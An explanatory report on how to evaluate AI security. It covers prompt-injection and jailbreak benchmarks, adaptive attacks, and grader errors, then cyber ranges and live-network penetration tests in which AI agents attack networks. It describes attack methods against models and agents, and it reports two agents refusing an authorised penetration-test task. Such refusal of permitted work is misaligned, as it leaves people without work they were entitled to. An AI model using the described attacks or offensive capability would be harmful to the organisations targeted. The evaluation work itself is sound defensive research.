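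## Prompt-injection resistance: why a low attack success rate is not a security rating

An agent that sorts alerts or reviews code has to read text that outsiders can write, such as a log entry or a comment. Before a company installs one, it needs to know both how well the agent does the work and how well it resists attacks hidden in that text. Evaluators usually report resistance as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed.

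An attack success rate is an average over the attacks that an evaluator chose to try, and an attacker needs only one that works. Describing an agent with a 1 percent rate as 99 percent secure, as a vendor might, is therefore misleading.

Suppose an evaluator tries 100 attacks on each of two agents, ten times per attack, and 10 of the 1,000 attempts succeed against each agent. One attack works all ten times on the first agent, and the other 99 never work. Ten different attacks work once each on the second agent. Both agents have an attack success rate of 1 percent, but an attacker who discovers the one reliable attack can control the first agent at will. Even the attacks that worked once on the second agent will usually fail.

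The choice of attacks can also change the average success rate a lot. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with several categories of jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get forbidden content out of a model, whereas a prompt injection usually comes from a third party. The most effective category produced unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time and the least effective 12.0 percent. An evaluator could therefore have reported almost any figure between the two for the same models by changing the mix of attacks.

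A low rate can coexist with many successful attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2 percent) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5 percent. If participants spread their attempts evenly across the models, even Opus 4.5 gave in about 100 times:

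272,000 / 13 × 0.005 ≈ 105

Attack success rates depend on how people search for attacks, since many of the failures were presumably drafts of an attack that later worked. A more skilled group would have needed fewer drafts, so the same model would have had a higher rate.

Dziemian and colleagues also released 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but not on any closed-source model. An evaluator who used only those 95 would have given every closed-source model a perfect score, although participants had broken each of those models with other attacks.

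### What 300 failed attacks can show

The 3 / *n* rule, used to estimate an upper bound on how often a patched program fails, also applies to prompt injection. If 300 independent attempts all fail, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 1 percent.

A 1 percent attack success rate is not reassuring when attackers can easily retry. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

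Stronger claims require much larger tests. Suppose a company expects 100 attacks and wants to be 95 percent confident that the chance of any success is below 5 percent:

- Highest acceptable success rate *p*: 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.0513%
- Failed attempts needed: 3 / 0.000513 ≈ 5,800

That is about 58 clean test attempts for every attack the company expects. At that ratio, 300 clean attempts cover only about five attacks.

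Many tests also contain fewer independent attempts than they seem to. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), part of the evaluation has 360 runs per setting, made up of 10 websites, 6 pop-ups, 2 malicious requests and 3 repeats of each combination. If all 360 runs had failed, the upper limit on the success rate would depend on which of these differences matter:

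| Assumption | Independent attempts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every run is independent | 360 | 0.8% |
| Repeats always give the same result | 120 | 2.5% |
| The website makes no difference either | 12 | 22% |

The limit also covers only attacks of the kind tested. A bank that tries 300 hostile emails on its assistant has learned little about hostile web pages, and nothing about an attack invented next month. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* allowed at most one search of up to ten rounds for each combination of page and defence, and similarly warns that its attack success rates are not upper bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

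### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can watch how a system responds and change the attack. Evaluators call this an adaptive attack, in contrast to a fixed list of attacks that worked on an earlier system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

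They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A company also needs to know how much effort an attack takes, since a defence that takes a week to break may be good enough to protect something of little value.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports newer results with a fixed budget. Its testers chose 1,024 tasks and attacked seven models on each, with up to 64 attempts per task. They started with the original attack and revised it until it worked or the attempts ran out. The results for six of the models were:

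| Model | Original attack | After adaptation | After adaptation, answer-only goals | After adaptation, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

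The original attacks gave the wrong ranking as well as rates that were far too low. Kimi K2 tied for second against the original attacks but came last against the adapted ones, while Sonnet 5 went from fourth to first. The early differences were also tiny, since 0.49 and 0.59 percent are five and six tasks out of 1,024.

Some of the increase could come from having 64 chances instead of one. If every attempt on Kimi K2 had an independent 0.59 percent chance, 64 attempts would succeed on about 31 percent of tasks, so the extra chances alone cannot explain the measured 95 percent. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation predicts 73 percent, more than twice the measured rate, so the attempts on a task were clearly not independent. Sonnet 5 probably resisted every version of the attack on some tasks, while attacks often succeeded on others.

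*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends separating these effects more directly, by repeating the unmodified request as many times as the attacker may try. It also recommends that evaluators report how the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of interactions, which is closer to what a company needs to know than a rate per attempt.

The last two columns matter to a buyer because the harm depends on the attacker's goal. A false answer may mislead the user, but a change to the application, such as a new payment or a deleted file, can do damage before anyone reads the answer. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41 percent of tasks with answer-only goals and 8 percent of those that required a change, so the overall rate of 31 percent understates the risk of a bad answer and overstates the risk of a harmful change.

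Some newer defences put a separate program between the agent and its tools to block any action that a written policy forbids, so they do not rely on the model to recognize an attack. Hostile text that misleads the model cannot mislead this program, because the program never interprets the text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test of such defences in which the attacker knows the policy and adapts to it. In June 2026 it still treated the outcome as an open question. The defences are a real improvement on earlier ones if they withstand such attacks. Otherwise, their low published attack success rates, like those of earlier defences, did not measure security.

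A defence that always enforces its policy can still fail to prevent harm, because the policy itself may permit harmful actions. For example, an assistant that is allowed to email any colleague can still send a colleague false information.

### Attacks that the evaluator counts wrongly

Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a success. An attack that works half of the time has a 50 percent chance of counting if the evaluator tries it once, a 0.1 percent chance if it must work ten times in a row, and a 99.9 percent chance if one success in ten tries is enough. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that published rates can drop sharply when evaluators require an attack to succeed more times, even though the attack is just as effective. For an agent that reads thousands of messages, the chance of at least one success is usually the relevant figure.

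Some test errors can make an agent look more secure than it is. If the hostile text never reaches the agent, the attack fails, and the evaluator may record this as resistance. A company would make the same mistake if it credited its staff with ignoring phishing emails that the spam filter had caught. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a test harness that stops the run when it cannot place the text where it was meant to go.

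A defence can also lower the attack success rate by making the agent useless. An agent that refuses to open any email has a rate of 0 percent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* therefore also measures how often the agent completes its legitimate task while under attack. If two agents both have a rate of 2 percent, but one finishes 90 percent of its work and the other 15 percent, only the first has a defence that a company could use.

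Other errors make an agent look less secure than it is. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a talk about attack and defence competitions, Jain notes that simple graders often mistake a safe refusal for a successful attack. For example, a grader that searches for a forbidden word would wrongly flag a refusal that repeats the word. One measure in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* counts an agent as compromised if it types anything into a fake sign-in page, so it may count agents that revealed no password.

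### What a simulated test leaves out

Evaluators usually attack an agent in a simplified copy of its surroundings, which can be misleading in both directions. Consider an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. For an attack to do harm, four things have to happen:

1. A stranger has to be able to start the agent.
2. The hostile text has to reach it.
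3. The model has to obey the text.
4. The agent has to have permission to do something harmful.

A test that hands the text straight to a model covers only the third step. If the project's owner must approve every run that a stranger starts, most attacks may never reach the model. The damage from a successful attack also depends on the agent's credentials, which don't affect the model's attack success rate. By default, GitHub gives an automated job a temporary credential for a single project, so an agent that obeys an attacker may have little to steal. If the owner has replaced it with a permanent credential for the whole organization, the same mistake could expose every private project.

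A simulation can also omit details that make an attack possible, such as how the real product stores credentials, displays the agent's output or connects to other services. An agent could resist every attack in the simulation and still leak data through a feature that exists only in the product.

For these reasons, an attack on a working system is better evidence than a simulated one. For others to reproduce the attack, researchers have to state the exact versions, the attacker's access, the agent's permissions and which safeguards were switched on. They also have to report which attempts failed and what stopped them. Such a report can prove that one system is insecure, but a buyer cannot use it to work out how many flaws remain or which of two models is harder to deceive.

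Benchmarks are still useful for comparing models, because every model can face the same attacks in the same environment. But *BrowseSafe++* shows how much the comparison depends on the attacks, since a buyer who trusted the fixed attacks would have preferred Kimi K2 to Sonnet 5.

### MLCommons: the case for a standard score

Buyers have few common measures for comparing AI systems. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, notes that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and have no obligation to publish the results. MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, wants to replace these private tests with a standard one. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced the first version of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025.

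The test sends each harmful request to a model in plain form and again as a jailbreak, and the same grader judges both answers. Its main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues used 264 requests in 11 categories of harm. The share of unsafe answers across eight open-weight models rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent:

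(100 − 11.08) − (100 − 18.65) = 7.57 percentage points

The paired design improves on an attack success rate alone. If a model gives unsafe answers to 18 percent of jailbreaks, the rate does not show whether the jailbreaks caused them or the model would have answered the plain requests too. The test also produces records that an auditor can check, and a company can run it again after adding a filter to see whether the filter helped.

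The gap between a model's rates of unsafe answers with and without an attack can still mislead on its own. If one model's rate rises from 2 to 12 percent under attack and another's rises from 20 to 22 percent, the second has the smaller gap, 2 points against 10, but gives almost twice as many unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues therefore advise reading the gap together with the baseline.

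Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had a negative gap, which means they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognized the jailbreaks, they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the grader may have failed to understand their answers. Only the first explanation would be evidence of security, and Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell which is right.

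Some of the baseline rates also depend on very few unsafe answers. Violent crime had the lowest baseline rate, 1.56 percent, and the largest gap, 15.11 points. With 24 requests and eight models, that baseline is 3 unsafe answers out of 192. The rise to 16.67 percent is far too large to be chance, but replacing a few requests could have changed the baseline a lot.

#### Errors in the grader

The grader, a group of language models, is a more serious problem. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human judgements, it marked 16.4 percent of unsafe answers as safe and 37.9 percent of safe answers as unsafe. The second figure cannot be right for the benchmark as a whole, because even a perfectly safe model would then get an unsafe rate of 37.9 percent, and the measured averages were 11.08 and 18.65 percent. The answers in the comparison may have been unusually hard to judge, or 37.9 percent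 may be the share of flagged answers that were safe. Either way, nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores.

Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but they consider the grader stable enough for relative grades. The benchmark divides each model's unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model. It grades a ratio of 0.5 or less as "Very Good" and a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 as "Good". They expect the division to offset part of the grader's error.

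That may help when the grader misses unsafe answers, but false alarms do not cancel out. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 5 percent of the time and the reference does so 20 percent of the time. The true ratio is 0.25, so the model deserves "Very Good". Now suppose the grader misses 16 percent of unsafe answers and flags 10 percent of safe ones for both models:

- Model: 0.84 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 13.7%
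- Reference: 0.84 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 24.8%
- Measured ratio: 13.7 / 24.8 = 0.55

The model drops to "Good", although the grader treated both models identically. The grades also depend on the reference. If the reference gave unsafe answers 20 percent of the time, a model that did so 29 percent of the time would still be graded "Good".

Even standard scores may not be comparable over time. The average gap fell from 19.81 points in the first version to 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues caution that this does not show that models improved, because the models, requests, attacks and grader all changed.

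For a company choosing an agent, the benchmark's scope matters more than any of these errors. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark uses known jailbreaks in single messages and does not test agents with tools, so a good grade is not evidence that an email assistant resists prompt injection. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test, but developers can still prepare for the published techniques that the attacks use.

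### "No Security Meter for AI"

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that a benchmark score cannot show that an AI system is secure. Schneier quoted the report and called it a good one. It treats security as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system work together. The same model could be harmless in an assistant that only reads documents and dangerous in one that can transfer money, so no score for the model alone can cover both.

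The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry focused on buffer overflows, a common programming error, and on penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The industry now focuses on prompt injection and on red teaming, which is much the same as penetration testing but for AI. These tests can prove that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, because a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not get in with the time and methods they had.

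Software engineers later added methods that look inside the system. They analysed the source code first, then the risks in the overall design, and eventually how an organization builds its software. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), for example, takes the last approach by recording the security activities that companies carry out. The institute thinks a similar change will "probably" work for AI. In the meantime, it recommends good assurance processes and cleaning up "WHAT piles", apparently a reference to training data, but it does not promise that any of this will produce a security meter.

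Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the institute, told Fortune (2026) that current benchmarks tend to measure how well AI systems perform security tasks rather than how secure they are. That is true of Cybench and ExploitGym, but the tests in this section attack the system itself. The institute also cites the Berkeley audit, in which an agent got high scores without solving any tasks. The audit showed that people could cheat on eight benchmarks of general ability, which is weak evidence about whether a prompt-injection test can measure resistance.

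In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers with the same budget succeeded on 31 percent of tasks against one model and 95 percent against another. This is a good reason to prefer the first model for that kind of work, though it does not show that the model is secure. The institute's claim that benchmarks "don't actually work" for measuring AI capabilities is therefore too strong.

### Does a good process prevent breaches?

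Assurance by process plausibly has an advantage over testing, because it can remove a danger that no test has found. For example, a team reviewing the design of an email assistant may notice that it does not need permission to delete messages. If the team removes that permission, no hostile email can make the assistant delete anything, even if the email uses an attack nobody has thought of yet.

However, a company can review its designs without making them more secure. *Toward a Research Software Security Maturity Model* (2013), which proposes such a model for scientific software, concedes that these models mostly measure the development process and not whether the software proves more secure in use. The paper argues that results are hard to define and to measure objectively in a reasonable time, which is true, but weak benchmarks are usually excused for the same reason.

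The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) awards a badge to projects that certify their own practices. The *agentic-security-harness* project page on its site explains that no set of practices can guarantee software without flaws, though good practices can help. For example, several people reviewing a change can catch flaws that a single developer would miss. This is a reason to expect fewer flaws, but it doesn't measure how many fewer.

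Counting breaches would not easily settle the question. Suppose a careful company suffers 10 breaches and detects nine, while a careless one suffers 20 and detects six. The careful company would report more breaches despite having fewer. Large companies may also have better processes and attract more attackers. A fair study would have to compare similar companies and look for undetected breaches, or follow the same companies before and after they changed their process.

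The evidence is even weaker for AI, because companies are unsure what a good process should include. Black Duck, which runs BSIMM and sells software security products, reports in the model's 15th edition that most participants had not yet defined the new ways AI exposes them to attack. A company could therefore have a mature process for ordinary software and no useful one for agents. Black Duck also reports that the use of adversarial tests had more than doubled since the previous edition. Attacking one's own product is part of a good process, so the institute's preferred approach still depends on tests and has some of their limits.

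McGraw has long-standing ties to this approach. According to the notice for a talk on his paper, *No Security Meter for AI* (McGraw, 2026), he was a board member of the software security firm Cigital and an adviser to Black Duck. These ties give him both expertise and a stake in the method. The paper does admit that process will not provide a meter either, which counts in its favour.

### How a buyer could compare two agents

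Suppose two vendors each sell an assistant that reads and answers email. One has a strong BSIMM assessment, and the other advertises an attack success rate of 0.5 percent. A buyer cannot use these results to rank the two products, because BSIMM rates the vendor, while the attack success rate measures the product's resistance to one set of attacks. *AgentStripes* (2026), a proposed maturity model for AI agents, notes that BSIMM and SAMM, a similar model, rate organizations. A vendor with an excellent process can still sell a risky product, particularly if a customer gives the product more permissions than it needs.

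The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, is a more useful precedent. It separates what a product claims to do from how rigorously evaluators checked the claim, and grades the rigour from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level does not mean that a product has more protections. Evaluators might thoroughly check one assistant's narrow claim that it cannot send email outside the company, but only superficially check another's broad claim that it resists prompt injection. A company that mainly fears data theft is probably better off with the first.

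The buyer could start by listing the actions each assistant can take without a person's approval. If a program outside the model enforces that list, an expert can inspect the program, and the expert's findings will not depend on how easily the model is deceived. For the remaining actions, the buyer could hire one team to attack both assistants in the buyer's setup, with the same budget and freedom to adapt for each. The team should report how many attempts it needed to first cause each harmful action, and how much ordinary work each assistant finished during the attacks. If one assistant blocks a payment that the other makes on the third attempt, the buyer has a reason to choose it that neither the BSIMM assessment nor the 0.5 percent rate could provide.

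## Cyber ranges and live networks: what a score says about real attacks

Few organizations would let an AI agent attack their whole network, so evaluators who want to predict what an agent could do to a real network usually build a simulated one, called a cyber range. Occasionally they get permission to use a live network. Both kinds of test are closer to a real attack than a capture-the-flag task, in which the agent typically faces one program and knows the program has a flaw.

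### The Last Ones

AISI built a range called The Last Ones to simulate an attack on a company. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from finding out which machines are on it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

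Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The simple margin of error used for the 54 web targets is unreliable for such a small sample. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, gives these 95 percent ranges for the true rate:

- 3 of 10: about 11 to 60 percent
- 6 of 10: about 31 to 83 percent

If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, with a true success rate of about 45 percent, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time. AISI also has a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. This makes a real improvement more likely, but three successes are not much evidence either.

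These intervals apply only to further attempts on the same range. A hundred more runs of The Last Ones would narrow them but would not show how the model would do on another company's network.

AISI says its ranges "lack security features that are often present, such as active defenders and defensive tooling". They also don't penalize an agent for setting off an alarm. The results support AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but AISI says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

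They could also understate the model's ability. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

### Zero Energy: more defences and no planted route

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The company has separate networks for corporate work, administration and research, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The agent has to recover a scrambled form of the research network's administrator password. AISI gave it this goal and no hints.

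GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be *p*¹²:

*p*¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 0.78

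An evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above about 78 percent. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* takes its headline from the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The Last Ones contained a route that its builders had planted. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers customers ranges with "known completion paths", but the company left such a path out when it helped AISI build Zero Energy. This makes the test more realistic but can make failures harder to interpret. If every model had failed, nobody could have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. Two models succeeded, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence that it was less capable under these conditions.

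The range still differed from a real company's network in ways that affect the score:

| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No security team watched the network or responded | Raises it |
| AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords | Raises it |
| A router error let the agents reach internal systems from the start | Raises it |
| AISI had disabled the models' safeguards | Raises it, compared with the public versions |
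| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |
| The agents had no human help, and a limited budget and harness | Lowers it |

The router error affects the meaning of the result most, because it let the agents skip the first stage AISI had intended, breaking into outward-facing machines. The test therefore shows that the agents could take over this network from inside it, but not whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

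The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' ability on this range, since more money or a better harness could only help. But their chance of success against a company with an alert security team could be much lower than 100 percent, so it would be wrong to treat the findings as a floor for that.

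Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. One reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, is that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. A range without defenders may therefore be a fair model of a company that has none.

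### Ten professionals and a live network

A live network has the users, forgotten machines and odd configurations that a range leaves out. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran their tests on the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws. They gave the same task to six existing agent setups and to two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model sends other models to investigate several targets at once, and another component checks their findings.

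Every valid finding earned points for how hard it was to find and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. These are some of the results:

| Participant | Findings | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
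| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues designed both the agent and the scoring system, but the result does not depend much on their formula. That version would have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty or on the number of valid findings. Three other setups found nothing because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo got stuck at the start.

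The agents raised far more false alarms than the professionals. By the published percentages, 14 of the agents' 41 findings were wrong (34 percent), compared with 2 of the professionals' 71 (3 percent). ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. It mistook the server's "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request, for a successful login.

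ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found they could control a Windows machine through a web page, but ARTEMIS reported only minor faults there and moved on. The same limitation helped on an older server, where the professionals gave up because their browsers wouldn't load its outdated page. ARTEMIS used a command-line tool and broke in.

When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was noticing flaws rather than exploiting them. On the 54 web targets, agents had more trouble exploiting flaws than noticing them, probably because they did not have to decide where to look.

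Lin and colleagues advertise a cost saving by comparing ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version used only GPT-5 and beat half of the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched each agent at all times and could stop it.

The study also made the attack easier than a real one. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, and all participants had a student account. But the short time made the task harder, since participants had ten hours for work that usually takes one or two weeks. The study is too small for firm conclusions about agents and professionals in general. An unrestricted gift from OpenAI paid for part of it.

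#### Did Cybench predict the result?

Three of these agents also have Cybench scores:

| Agent | Cybench | Live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

The choice of harness made almost no difference to GPT-5's score on Cybench, but on the live network GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. Lin and colleagues expected this, because ARTEMIS is built to organize long work across many machines, which a single puzzle does not require. The two models in CyAgent also swapped ranks, although a difference of about four points from one run each could easily be chance.

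Lin and colleagues observed that leading models scored around 50 percent or less on benchmarks such as Cybench and CVE-Bench, while real attackers were already using AI often and successfully. The best models have since saturated Cybench, but the observation still shows that a mediocre score doesn't prove a model is safe.

Their explanation is that the benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of real networks. That complexity can make attacks harder or easier, since real networks have defenders but also reused passwords and careless employees. Attackers can also choose the easiest targets and take over where the model gets stuck, so a model that fails half of a set of hard puzzles on its own could still save a criminal a lot of time.

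### Counting findings instead of flags

A professional penetration test produces a report that lists many flaws, so whether an agent captures a single flag is a poor measure of how well it does this work. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring the report itself. Experts first list the known flaws in a target. A language model then identifies which entries on that list each of the agent's findings might describe. A matching algorithm counts each entry at most once, so an agent that reports the same login flaw three times gets credit for it once.

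One of the study's three test applications came from a benchmark that scores agents only on whether they obtain a single flag. The study's experts listed 20 flaws in that application. An agent that reported 19 of them but didn't obtain the flag would have scored 0 on the original benchmark.

The list of flaws in a realistic target is never complete, which was also a problem for EVMbench. Conde and colleagues therefore want experts to periodically review findings that aren't on the list, add the real flaws and rescore earlier runs. This corrects the score of an agent that found a flaw the experts had missed, but the list will still omit flaws that neither experts nor agents have noticed.

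They also recommend scoring several runs together, because a company may test the same system repeatedly. Suppose a target has ten flaws. An agent finds two in each of three runs, with one false alarm each time. If the three runs find four different flaws in total and the false alarms are all different:

| | One run | Three runs combined |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2 / 10 = 20% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Precision | 2 / 3 = 67% | 4 / 7 = 57% |

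Combining three runs helped some agents much more than others. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent Strix nearly doubled its recall and stayed fairly precise, while PentAGI accumulated so many false alarms that its precision fell markedly. Averaging the runs would have hidden this difference.

The matching looks reliable. In a check on 50 findings that experts had already judged, the chosen model made about one mistake per run. But the three targets were small applications, at least two of them built to be vulnerable, so testing them is still very different from attacking a live network. Most of the team works at Ethiack, a company that sells automated penetration tests. The team has published its list of flaws and its code, so others can check both.

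### FrontierCyber: real systems with no planted flaws

Irregular, which earlier tested agents on web challenges, tries to combine real targets with repeatable conditions. Its *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark, released in June 2026, that uses current phones, databases, routers and other products. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. In one challenge, the agent has to read a file on a phone from an app that lacks permission to read it. In another, it starts with only the ability to send the phone a text message.

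Irregular fixes the starting position, tools, budget and goal, but lets the agent choose how to reach it. The system reveals a flag only when the agent reaches the goal.

When designers plant a flaw, they know roughly how difficult the challenge is. When no flaw has been planted, Irregular has to predict the difficulty from features such as the programming language, how thoroughly others have searched the code, and how many steps an attack would probably need. It sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands and compares its predictions with what models achieve.

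To credit partial progress, Irregular places markers in the system. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to see which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's protections. This method could miss some progress, because models do not always write down what they have seen. Experts review cases that a program cannot settle.

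Real products change, so Irregular records each version of the benchmark as a snapshot, but scores on the same snapshot still aren't comparable over time. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains that if someone publishes a flaw in July, a model tested in September may be able to exploit it without having to discover it. Irregular therefore says evaluators should compare models only on the same snapshot and at the same time, and should report the date.

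Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two models on one snapshot of 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is too large to be chance. Even if the two models had solved entirely different challenges, equally good models would almost never split 86 to 34. Irregular does not give the date of either run, so some of the improvement could still reflect flaws published between them.

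The difficulty bands are much less convincing. If the predictions were right, success should fall as the bands get harder. But Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular does not discuss this. A claim that Astra "solves 39 percent of hard challenges" therefore depends on a label that the results do not support. AISI similarly misjudged difficulty when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

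The zeros in the Elite band are also hard to interpret because those challenges, like some of the tasks in ExploitGym, may have no solution. Nobody has shown that the products contain a suitable flaw.

Irregular sells evaluations and, in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, names OpenAI and Anthropic as partners that use its tests. It carried out the Astra evaluation with OpenAI and thanked the company for its commitment to security. Outsiders cannot check most of the findings yet because Irregular is withholding details while manufacturers repair the flaws.

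### Capability and risk

All of these tests measure what a model can do under stated conditions. The risk to an organization also depends on who wants to attack it, whether they can get a suitable model, what an attack costs and how the organization responds.

Suppose an agent always takes over a network once it is inside. If attackers get it inside 5 percent of the networks they target, and defenders stop four out of five of those attacks, the chance of a takeover is:

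0.05 × 1 × 0.2 = 1%

If a weaker model succeeded half as often but ten times as many criminals could use it, it would cause five times as many takeovers despite its lower score.

The AISI tests used models without the safeguards that the public versions have, so most criminals could not have repeated the tests. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in 2025. Haigh now puts the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open models with cyber skills like Astra's during 2027. Many more attackers could then use such skills, even though the evaluation score would be the same.

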